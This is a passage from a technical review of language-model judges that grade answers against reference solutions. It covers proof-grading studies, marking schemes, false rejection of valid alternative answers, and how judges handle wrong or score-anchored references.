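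Judges still favoured their own work when they shared a reference. Even with both documents, Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 marks too many on average, while its marks for o3's proofs were almost exactly right.

### Polished errors and undervalued proofs

Ma and colleagues compared o3's marks with and without the materials to see where the materials help. Without them, o3 gave weak proofs 1.7 marks too many on average, and strong proofs 0.8 marks fewer than it did with them. It also gave 1.4 marks too many on problems it could not solve well itself. This fits the finance results of Krumdick and colleagues, in which judges needed the expert's answer most on questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

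The researchers then read the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the materials differed most, in every case by at least four marks. Of these proofs, 80% were polished but contained a fundamental logical error. One proof of a 2022 problem from the Putnam, a North American university competition, relied on an inequality that fails for some values. o3 detected this error with the materials and gave the proof 1 mark, but without them it rated the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. The 80% is not an estimate of how often good presentation misleads judges, because these are the most extreme cases and they compare two versions of one judge.

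ProofGrader still makes mistakes in both directions. It gave 10.8% of proofs more than one mark too many and 12.2% more than one mark too few. In the first group, some proofs had the same structure as the marking scheme but a false central claim. The sound or nearly sound proofs that it marked too low had other problems:

- One proof by DeepSeek-R1 began with wrong equations, then started again and reached a valid argument. People grade the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned attempt.
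- In a geometry proof, o3 used a valid method with coordinates but mislabelled a point. ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the point as unproved.
- Sometimes ProofGrader counted one error twice, by withholding the marks for several steps and then making a deduction for the same flaw.

None of these proofs lost marks simply for taking an unexpected route. But the study has no separate figures for such proofs, so it doesn't show how often ProofGrader rejects them.

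The experts who reviewed the model-written schemes noticed a bias towards the official solution. For one problem, the model's scheme gave partial marks for steps of that solution, while the competition's scheme gave them for the strength of the bound a student had proved, by any method. Students can earn marks by more routes when a scheme rewards results rather than steps, and the person writing the scheme can often choose which to reward.

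### Choosing among several reference solutions

One way to allow for other routes is to collect more reference solutions. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, took solutions from an online mathematics forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs in five steps:

1. **Cluster the solutions.** The model discards posts that are only comments and breaks each solution into two to five main steps, the ideas that unlock the problem. Solutions with the same main steps in the same order form a cluster. The model picks one solution to represent each cluster, preferably a short one.
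2. **Match the candidate proof.** The model breaks the proof into main steps too, and selects the representative that shares the most opening steps with it, in order. If there is a tie, it counts the steps that appear in the same order anywhere in the two proofs. If they are still tied, it takes the first on the list.
3. **Analyse the reference.** It divides the selected solution into main steps and smaller ones, and explains what each main step achieves.
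4. **Build a marking scheme.** It distributes seven marks among the main steps, with deductions for missing smaller steps.
5. **Grade the proof.** It looks for errors and for contradictions with the reference, traces which later steps depend on each error, and awards marks.

The researchers tried three other versions of the scheme. One gives more marks to ideas that are harder to find, another gives marks for the intermediate results ("milestones") a proof reaches, and a hybrid combines the two. Using Gemini as the judge, they tested all of them on 90 of Gemini's own proofs of problems shortlisted for the IMO, and on proofs by 12 models from MathArena, a website that publishes expert marks for recent competition problems.

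| Method | MathArena: error | MathArena: weighted kappa | IMO shortlist: error | IMO shortlist: weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Five steps, plain | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| More marks for harder ideas | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Marks for milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
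| Hybrid | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

As in the ProofGrader study, a reference solution alone helped a little and a marking scheme helped much more. The single-pass judge could recognise complete proofs, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 marks, even to a proof that made no progress. Averaging several single-pass runs didn't consistently help, so the five-step method's gains probably don't come from its extra computation.

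These results also strengthen the case for schemes. The human graders hadn't used the ones Gemini built, so sharing a scheme cannot explain the improvement. The best figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers tried four versions on the same proofs, but even the plain version did far better than a single pass.

### When an alternative step earns marks

Mahdavi and colleagues set four conditions for a main step that differs from the reference:

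- It must provide an equivalent insight into the problem and lead to the same type of resolution.
- The steps after it must still follow logically.
- It must not contradict any key fact in the reference solution.
- The proof must justify it completely. An incomplete alternative earns nothing, even if the central idea is right.

These rules work well when a candidate proves a single step differently from the reference. For example, if the reference is the induction on odd numbers, a candidate might prove the step from *n* to *n* + 1 with a picture, by adding an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 dots to a square of *n*² dots. The picture proves the same step as the algebra, so it should earn the same marks.

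The proof that adds the sum forwards and backwards is much harder to fit, because it has no step from *n* to *n* + 1 or anything equivalent. A judge that applied the first condition literally could deny a complete and correct proof most of the marks. Clustering prevents this if someone on the forum used the same method. If nobody did, the matching step must still select a reference. When no representative shares any step with the proof, they all tie, and the rules select the first on the list.

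Even a familiar proof can be matched to the wrong reference. If it proves two independent facts in the opposite order from the reference it most resembles, it may share no opening step with that reference, and a less similar one could be chosen instead.

The fourth condition is also stricter on unusual routes than on expected ones. A proof that follows the reference but misses a small step may lose only half a mark, while a proof with a similar gap in an alternative main step loses all the marks for that step. The rule makes it harder to earn credit for a vague idea, but it penalizes original but unfinished proofs most.

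The references may also contain mistakes. The clustering prompt keeps forum solutions that might be wrong, but the grading prompt tells the judge that the reference is guaranteed to be correct. A sound proof could then lose marks for contradicting a mistake in the reference.

It might be safer to check first whether the proof is complete and valid, and to use the scheme only if it isn't. Ma and colleagues tested a similar procedure, in which the judge decided whether a proof was correct and listed its errors before marking it. This reduced o4-mini's marking error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. These averages don't show how the change affected the few proofs with unusual routes, which it is meant to protect.

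### Whether strong judges still need a reference

For a verdict of correct or incorrect, strong judges seem to gain little from a reference solution. Dekoninck and colleagues tested eight judges on 292 proofs, with and without the official solution. The table shows how often five of them agreed with the human verdict:

| Judge | Without the solution | With the solution | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
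| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 75.4% | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.9% | +3.1 |
| o3 | 83.1% | 85.9% | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 82.7% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 89.0% | −0.3 |

The researchers describe the gains as small and not statistically significant. GPT-5 was already close to the 90.4% agreement between human graders. If about 5% of the verdicts are wrong, as they estimate, even a perfect judge would match only about 95% of them, so there was little room for improvement.

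This differs from the finance questions, where judges graded much better with an expert's answer. A wrong figure often looks as plausible as the right one, but a proof includes its reasoning, so a judge can find a false step without knowing another proof. To give partial marks, the judge must also know how much of the work remains. On that task, GPT-5's error fell from 1.71 to 1.02 when it had a marking scheme.

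Work from 2026 also suggests that judging whether a proof is correct or incorrect is the easier task. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts as well as leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, has three people grade every graduate-level proof in addition to a model judge that is given a reference solution. But that judge is GPT-4o, which was the weakest judge in the ProofGrader study when given both documents.

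In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models give partial marks to 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. In one setting the models had both the reference solution and the marking scheme, and in another they had neither. Two experts agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.76, and no model reached that level. The researchers also propose a method in which a model defends every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these defences are, with more ratings for the most promising marks. They report that this method's weighted kappa is 26.4% higher than ProofGrader's.

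Ospanov and colleagues made their 48 solutions by inserting errors into the official ones. This gives them good control over which errors the judge has to find, but every candidate proof starts from the official route. A judge could do very well on this test and still reject a correct proof that takes a different route.

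## Tasks with many acceptable answers

Two good news summaries or restaurant recommendations may have little in common, and there is no way to check them comparable to checking the logic of a proof. A judge that compares a candidate answer with an expert's will therefore find many differences and must decide which are mistakes.

### How likeness turns into a penalty

Suppose the expert's answer to the dinner question names a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn, then gives its opening hours and prices. One candidate answer names the same restaurant but gives the address of a branch that has closed. Another begins with directions, names an equally good restaurant in Queens and leaves out the prices. The second answer is better, but the first is more similar to the expert's, so a judge that scores similarity will give the first a higher score.

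Such a judge deducts marks for both mistakes and choices, which an expert would keep apart. The choices can concern content (which restaurant), order (directions first) or emphasis (location over price). Most differences of substance are mistakes on the lease question but choices on the dinner question, where a good answer loses marks for each one.

The prompt can make this worse. RefEval, the prompt by Shi and colleagues, has a rule against extra content. The rule is a sensible defence against padding, but it also makes the length of the expert's answer a limit. An expert may stop at three sentences because she is busy, even when she could have added a correct fourth.

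### Short official answers

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge rejects good answers when the official ones are short. They collected 876 questions that people sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency and the officers' replies. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is legally "windowless", which affects whether the storey needs equipment such as sprinklers.

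GPT-4o graded the answers against the official reply. Its instructions were to give a 1 if the answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to that reply, and a 0 otherwise. To check the grading, two of the researchers marked answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

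The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People accepted 72.0% of the answers, so the judge rejected 15% of the good ones (10.8/72.0) and accepted about 3% of the bad ones. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% according to the judge, about ten points lower than according to people.

Chae and colleagues found that the judge wrongly rejected answers mostly when the official reply was concise and the candidate answer was more specific. It also rejected some correct answers for being less specific than it required. Self-preference doesn't explain these errors, because GPT-4o was grading its own answers and self-preference would have made it too lenient.

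The true rate of false rejection could be higher, because the two human raters may have rejected some answers that a fire officer would have accepted. They also had the official reply, along with the relevant law, and the task did not require legal expertise. Most of these questions have a settled answer, but responses can vary in how much they say about it, so false rejections can occur even when the answer is settled.

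### A reference summary beside the article

The writer of a news summary has more freedom, because they must choose which facts to include. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 preprint from the company Hosho, tested how a reference affects the grading of such summaries. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 310 summaries for factual errors. People had already marked 320 sentences in these summaries as containing an error and 312 as correct. The judge received each summary alone, with a correct human-written summary, with the original article, or with both.

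In the table below, precision is the share of the judge's complaints that concern a real error. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is chance.

| Material shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

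The judge did no better with the reference summary alone than with neither the summary nor the article. Giving it the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference summary removed 0.160 (82%) of that gain. With both texts, the judge found 93% of the errors, up from 84% with the article alone, but it also flagged more than twice as many correct sentences.

The likely reason is that the reference doesn't support a faithful sentence about a fact it leaves out, so the judge reports the sentence as an error. It is harder to explain why the judge did this even when the prompt also included the article, which does support the sentence. The preprint suggests that the judge compares the two short texts because that is easier than searching a long one, but the experiment didn't test this.

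There is only weak evidence that the reference alone made the judge more likely to flag correct sentences as wrong. When a small language model was used to match the judge's complaints to sentences, the rise from 80% to 85% was not statistically significant (p = 0.133). Under a stricter method, which required a complaint to overlap with quoted text, the rise was just significant (p = 0.047). Adding the reference to the article did much more harm, and two further runs gave almost the same balanced accuracy (0.619 and 0.627).

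This is a hard test for a reference because the judge had to find factual errors, and a short reference summary cannot show whether a fact it omits was in the article. A judge asked which of two summaries is better might make better use of the reference. The result also comes from one set of summaries and one judge.

On factual questions with a single correct answer, the same judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help and 0.919 with the reference answer. Giving the judge the reference answer as well as the relevant background knowledge raised balanced accuracy by 0.051, whereas giving it a reference summary as well as the article lowered it by 0.151. This comparison was exploratory, though two repeat runs agreed with it. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as text length, so the number of acceptable answers may not explain the whole difference.

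A judge may compare answers with a reference even when nobody supplies one. On the factual questions, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. According to the preprint, the question leads the judge to form its own idea of the answer, which then works like a reference. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this is only a plausible guess. If it is right, judging open tasks without a reference has a milder version of the same problem.

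The researchers wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81 of them. They report that only 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 went in the predicted direction. The predictions that a reference would do worse than the article, and that it would cancel much of the article's benefit, held. But the researchers recorded both in a private repository that outsiders can't check, and they wrote the second after seeing how the reference did alone. The paper's theory treats a judge as a kind of control system. Most of its numerical predictions failed, so the measurements are more useful than the theory.

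False complaints do more damage when a system acts on them. In another experiment, a model revised 1,080 responses after reading complaints from a judge that had seen the responses but not the instructions they were meant to follow. The share of requirements met, as checked by a program, fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no complaints, the share rose to 87%. The judge's complaints led the model to break 331 requirements it had previously met, including 185 that the judge had wrongly reported as failures. The judge had no reference in this experiment, but false complaints caused by a reference could do similar harm.

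### Physics questions with a solution

Yeadon and colleagues tested AI marking in physics, on both tasks with settled answers and open tasks. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from school exams and university textbooks. The models marked every answer without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false solution. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five, made the false solutions by changing the official ones, for example by flipping a sign or making a number ten times too large. Three people also marked the answers, with the official solution but not the full marking scheme, and their majority verdict served as the standard.

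The table gives the average error as a fraction of the marks available.

| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

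The official solution lowered every judge's error, though none had an error as low as the human markers' 0.051. That figure slightly understates human error, because each marker helped to set the majority verdict. The false solution roughly doubled or tripled the judges' error but harmed the ranking of the answers less. For the average of the five marks, the rank correlation with the human marks was 0.849 without a solution, 0.885 with the official one and 0.772 with the false one.

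Seeing the official solution helped the judges catch bad answers but did not help them accept good ones. People gave full marks to 652 of the answers, so a judge could err on these only by marking too low. The error of the average mark on these answers was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. The overall figures imply that the error on the other 499 answers fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

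The most extreme disagreements show the same pattern. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. With the official solution, they did so for only 2. But the number of answers that got zero from all five judges and full marks from people rose from 9 to 12. An increase of three is too small to prove that solutions cause false rejection, but the solutions did not prevent it.

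The wrongly rejected answers came from questions that allow some variation. One question asks for an estimate of how many books fit in a library. Another asks for the difference in length between two sports fields, and the judges rejected 9.361 yards because the expected answer was 9.4. Others ask for an explanation, which a student can phrase in many correct ways. A reference solution gives one acceptable estimate or wording but doesn't show how much an answer can differ from it and still be correct.

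The researchers also had the judges mark answers to 771 university exam questions without available solutions. The judges' error was higher, at 0.202 to 0.250, and rank correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. These questions carry more marks and usually require longer derivations, so the lack of a solution explains only part of the difference.

### Physics essays and unreliable human marks

The essays covered topics such as the debate between the philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn about how science works. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words, and five people with experience of the course gave them marks out of 100. The same five models then marked 55 scripts in three ways: with no guidance, with a guide to the course content and ideas an essay might include, and with that guide plus five other scripts and their human marks as examples. The examples ranged from very weak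 to very strong.

| Marking condition | Average mark | Spread (standard deviation) | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and graded examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |

The last two columns compare the average of the models' five marks with the average human mark, but for the human markers they compare one person with another.

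Guidance did not improve the ranking and barely changed the average mark. Its effect on the error depended on the model. GPT-5.2's error fell from 11.0 to 8.7, while Grok's rose from 9.6 to 14.5. The graded examples moved the average mark close to the human one and cut the error by three quarters, but the rank correlation stayed near zero. The models had learned what marks people usually give but not how to tell which essays should get them, so their results were close to those of the imaginary marker who gives every essay the average mark.

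The models' error of 3.2 is less than half the typical difference between two human markers, but this doesn't mean that the models mark better than people. The error is measured against the average of five human marks, which varies less than one person's mark and so is easier to get close to.

The near-zero correlations do not show that the models are bad at judging essays, because the human marks are so unreliable. The rank correlation between two human markers averaged only 0.054. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between scripts, was 0.035. Averaging five markers helps, but the standard formula for the reliability of an average still gives a low figure:

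5 × 0.035 / (1 + 4 × 0.035) ≈ 0.15

Even a judge that knew the true quality of every script would have an expected correlation with such an average of only about 0.39, the square root of the average's reliability. With only 55 scripts, each measured correlation has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. For the models without guidance, the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.34, so the experiment could barely distinguish a useless judge from an excellent one.

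For the same reason, it can't show whether guidance helps or harms. It does show that a developer who reports only the average error could mistake a judge that copies the usual marks for one that can grade. No one can count false rejections here either, because the people who set the standard disagree about which essays are good. The scripts may have been similar in quality, since combining five essays evens out their strengths and weaknesses. A useful test would need essays that differ enough for people to rank them consistently.

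### Telling the judge to accept equivalents

The easiest remedy is to tell judges to accept other good answers. In the prompt that came with the official solution, Yeadon and colleagues told judges to give credit for an alternative method if it was clearly correct. The judges still wrongly gave zero to those 12 answers. The instruction may have prevented other mistakes, but the researchers didn't test the prompt without it. They also told the judges to be strict about what earned credit, which may have made the instruction less effective.

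A general instruction also leaves the hardest part to the judge, which is recognising that two answers are equivalent. The expert can help by stating what may vary. For the library question, the expert could write that any estimate within a factor of three is acceptable. For the dinner question, the expert could write that the restaurant is only an example and that any place that serves vegan food and is open on Tuesday evenings will do. Such a note takes a minute to write and makes clear whether the reference is the only acceptable answer or one of many.

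### Criteria that name a quality

A checklist can also leave room for choice if its criteria describe what a good answer achieves. For the essay on Popper and Kuhn, the criterion "mentions the 1919 eclipse" would rule out a different but equally good example, while "supports its main claim with a relevant episode from the history of science" would allow either example. The second criterion is harder to apply because the judge has to decide what is relevant.

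Yeadon and colleagues found good agreement between models and human markers on a task with criteria of this kind. Three models marked 1,400 scientific plots from 100 pieces of coursework on a scale from 0 to 5, without a reference plot. A top mark required a correct and clear plot with sensible axes, units, labels and scale, which many different plots could satisfy. The rank correlations with human marks were between 0.84 and 0.91. But much of the ranking was easy, because the coursework included AI-made submissions that scored far lower than the students' (40.7 against 64.3 out of 70). The models also saw the code and notes that came before each plot. The study shows that a model can mark varied work without a reference, but not that the wording of the scale caused the agreement.

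*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested the effect of criteria more directly, on 166 answers to questions about supplied passages. Telling the judge exactly what counted as a defect removed an average of 3.6 false complaints per error-free answer, more than any other change to the prompt, but did not help it find more real errors. On a different task, however, a list of 25 types of error raised the share of real errors the judge found by 7.7 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 19 points. A long list of possible faults may lead a judge to report faults that aren't there.

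### Several references

Another remedy is to collect answers from several experts and accept a candidate that matches any of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge using any one reference accepts 40% of the acceptable answers and wrongly rejects the other 60%. If the references cover answers independently, a judge using three would wrongly reject 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the acceptable answers.

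The benefit depends on how the judge combines the references. Some developers might run the judge once with each reference and take a majority vote. The table shows the share of acceptable answers that each rule for combining references would reject in the toy model.

| Number of references | Accept if any reference matches | Accept if most references match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% |
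| 5 | 7.8% | 68.3% |

With a majority vote, adding references makes false rejection worse. If three experts recommend three different restaurants, an answer that names one of them is rejected by two votes to one. Voting is useful when all the references say much the same thing, because it can cancel out a judge's random mistakes.

An experiment with majority voting therefore can't show whether several references cover more good answers. If five votes are only slightly more accurate than one, the judge may have made few random mistakes to cancel, and more references could still help under the other rule. Pairwise tests like those of Shi and colleagues can't show this either, because they don't reveal false rejections. To measure coverage, a researcher would need to collect varied answers that experts have accepted and count how many the judge rejects as references are added.

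The toy model is also too optimistic, because experts tend to think of the same answers. Suppose half of the acceptable answers are conventional, and each reference covers 70% of them. The other half are unusual, and each reference covers 10% of them. One reference still misses 60% of all acceptable answers, but three now miss 37.8%, and nearly all of those are unusual. It would therefore help to ask the second expert for a good answer that differs from the first, instead of collecting answers independently.

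Accepting an answer that matches any reference also increases the risk of accepting bad answers. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers with each reference, and these mistakes are independent across references, it will accept 14.3% with three. Choosing the closest reference first, as in the work on proofs, might limit this. RevisEval avoids the need for a large collection of references by making a new one from each candidate answer, but it adds no expert knowledge.

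### Showing the source instead

The judge can check a summary's facts against the original article without a reference summary. This method was the best of the four conditions for news summaries, although the judge still flagged 31% of correct sentences.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tests several ways of presenting a source to the judge, using answers to questions about supplied passages. With only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full text. Its false complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the researchers numbered the sentences of the full source and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell to 2.88. But in a larger set of answers, false complaints rose from 12.4 with no source to 20.9 with a passage from an unrelated question.

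Giving the judge a source doesn't always help much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. A judge can use the source to check whether every sentence in a summary is true, but not whether the summary includes the most important facts. An expert could mark those facts in the source and let the writer choose what else to include, much as the assessors at TREC separated vital facts from optional ones. For many open tasks, such as writing an essay or giving personal advice, no single source contains what the judge needs.

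### Sending doubtful cases to people

If several judges mark each answer, people could review only the answers on which the judges disagree. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well this would work on their school and textbook questions, using judges that were not given a solution. The 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error, which human review would remove. On essays, the marks with the most disagreement tended to have slightly smaller errors, so reviewing them would be less useful than reviewing a random sample.

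Even on settled questions, this method can't detect a good answer that every judge rejects. All five judges gave zero to 12 correct answers, and their agreement would have made those verdicts look the safest.

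## Wrong references and disagreement among experts

Suppose the accountant who answered the lease question had counted ten months of the lease in 2023 instead of nine. The expense in the reference would be $8,750, but a judge that worked out the answer itself would get $7,875. If the judge graded by the reference, it would accept the wrong figure and reject the right one. It could instead grade by its own answer.

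### When to defer and when to overrule

Overruling the reference is better in this case, but the judge can't directly tell a mistaken reference from a gap in its own knowledge. If the accounting standard had changed after the judge's training, the expert's figure would also differ from the judge's, and a judge confident in its outdated figure would overrule the expert and reject correct answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges grade against their own answers and found that grading got worse on questions the judge had answered wrongly.

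Deferring to the reference is the better policy whenever references are right more often than the judge, assuming that their mistakes are independent. Let *r* be the share of references that are right and *c* the share of questions the judge answers correctly. The reference is right and the judge wrong with probability *r*(1 − *c*), and the judge is right and the reference wrong with probability *c*(1 − *r*). The first probability is larger whenever *r* is larger than *c*.

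If 95% of references are right and the judge answers 80% of questions correctly, the probability that only the reference is right is 0.19, and the probability that only the judge is right is 0.04. The reference is therefore right almost five times as often as the judge when exactly one of them is right. In MT-Bench, only 25 of the 40 maths and reasoning references were correct, so the same probabilities would be 0.125 and 0.30, and the same judge should overrule the reference when they disagree. Developers rarely know how accurate the references or the judge are, and the judge's accuracy, *c*, varies a lot from question to question.

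Sometimes the reference and the candidate are both right. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, which ignored the reference in one of them. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answered a less obvious reading of it, such as who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer said that the question was about the characters in the story and identified them correctly, and the judge accepted it. The researchers count this as the judge's one error but admit that the answer is hard to fault.

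Asking whether the judge or the reference is more often right makes less sense on open questions. If a dietitian's reference is short because clients need short advice, a judge that rewards detail anyway is replacing the dietitian's standard with its own, not correcting a mistake. The developer is then back to reference-free judging without knowing it.

### Swapping true references for false ones

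*Judging Against the Reference* measures how often judges do this on factual questions. The researchers replaced the correct references with false ones for 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. In a *random swap*, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, "Bing Russell" replaced "Shere Khan" as the reference for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a wrong but believable answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland is made of.

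Each question also had two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one, which makes four pairings of reference and answer. The judge should mark an answer as correct if it matches the reference in the prompt, even if that reference is false. "Accuracy" in this study therefore measures how often the judge follows the reference.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

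| Judge | Random swap: true reference | Random swap: false reference | Plausible swap: true reference | Plausible swap: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

SciQ was the hardest set for most judges, perhaps because scientific facts are stable and models have learned them well. On the other three sets, GPT-4o lost between 27 and 37 points with random swaps.

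On SciQ with random swaps, the accuracy for each pairing shows what went wrong. These figures don't always average exactly to the overall accuracy.

| Reference | Candidate answer | Verdict the reference requires | GPT-4o | Qwen-3-30B-think | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | correct | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| true | false | incorrect | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| false | true | incorrect | 85.5% | 74.6% | 91.8% |
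| false | false, matches the reference | correct | 14.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the false reference. Qwen-3-30B-think, a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons at length before answering, accepted nearly all of them. Its main error was accepting a quarter of the true answers, even though they contradicted the reference.

If the false references were an expert's real mistakes, a developer would want the judge to accept true answers and reject false ones, even when that contradicts the reference. GPT-5 did this in only 4.7% of cases, because it followed the false reference almost every time. GPT-4o did it in about 50%, but it rejected 86.0% of the false answers and 85.5% of the true ones when given a false reference, so it was applying neither the expert's standard nor its own knowledge.

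A wrong reference causes more grading errors when the judge follows references more closely. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, false solutions also greatly increased the marking errors of much newer models. Developers who switch to a judge that follows references more closely therefore have more reason to check them.

### Whether stronger judges are immune

The researchers conclude that every judge is vulnerable and that greater size doesn't help. The evidence supports the point about size for models that answer without extended reasoning. Random swaps on NQ-Open lowered Qwen-2.5's score by 23.7 points with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion.

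The conclusion doesn't fit GPT-5, which never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. It also fits the reasoning versions of Qwen-3 badly. With random swaps on SciQ, the 4-billion-parameter version lost 40.0 points and the 30-billion-parameter version lost 13.8, while Qwen-3-30B without extended reasoning lost 49.3. Training a model to reason seems to make it follow the reference much more closely, and size may help once it has that training, although only GPT-5 was close to immune to the swaps. This reading is tentative because the study included only three reasoning models, but it is more accurate than calling the problem a fundamental limitation of judges.

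### What makes a judge ignore the reference

In another test, the researchers asked each judge the questions and, wherever its answer differed from the original reference, swapped in that answer as a false reference. The gap in accuracy between the original and the swapped references almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that judges can follow the grading instructions but fail to when the reference contradicts their own answer.

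The result supports the narrower claim that contradiction alone is not enough to make a judge overrule a reference. On these questions the *original* reference contradicted the judge's answer, yet the judge did about as well with it as with its own. The judge had got these questions wrong, so its confidence in many of its answers was probably low. Some of the contradictions were also slight. For example, when a question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

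Two other results suggest that a judge's confidence matters. Judges ignored the reference more often when the false answer was a very famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one. They ignored it less often on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge is weakest. This helps developers, because an up-to-date reference is most likely to be right, and the judge out of date, on these questions.

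Changing the prompt helped only a little. The researchers tried four alternatives with GPT-4o, whose accuracy gap on SciQ was 48.7 points with random swaps. An instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 34.1, while worked examples with swapped references left it at 49.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2, and a majority vote over several of these attempts gave 65.4. In 50 cases where the reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, GPT-4o had explicitly used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli example, its reasoning described the reference as incorrect, and it failed the answer for matching that reference.

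Step-by-step reasoning did reduce the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets, and for random swaps on PopQA (from 27.1 to 15.7). It may help a judge compare similar answers carefully, but it may also give the judge more chance to notice an absurd reference. None of these prompts was tried on GPT-5, where there was little gap to reduce. The study also covers only short factual answers. A questionable step in a treatment plan is harder to spot than an absurd reference like Bing Russell in *The Jungle Book*, so judges may overrule references less often on such tasks, which could make their grading better or worse.

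### References with marks attached

A reference can mislead a judge without containing a false statement. Developers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, were using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. Because of this, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a reference has a score attached.

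The study used two datasets of responses that humans had scored from 1 to 5, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001). Each question already had a reference answer with a score of 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote additional answers for scores 1 to 4, taking turns to write an answer and to check that it matched the description of its score. Five judges then scored the responses, either with one reference and its score in the prompt or with no reference.

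When the reference had a mark from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the responses similar marks. A judge shown a 2-point reference gave too many 2s, even though the quality of the reference is unrelated to the quality of the response being graded. References with a mark of 5 did not have this effect, and they gave the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores.

Adding a full-mark reference still changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset. For GPT-4o, it changed 46% of scores on both datasets, about twice as many as when the researchers listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5. But these changes were mostly useful. On FLASK, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.553 without a reference and 0.634 with a full-mark one, although the second figure also benefits from a majority vote over three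 runs.

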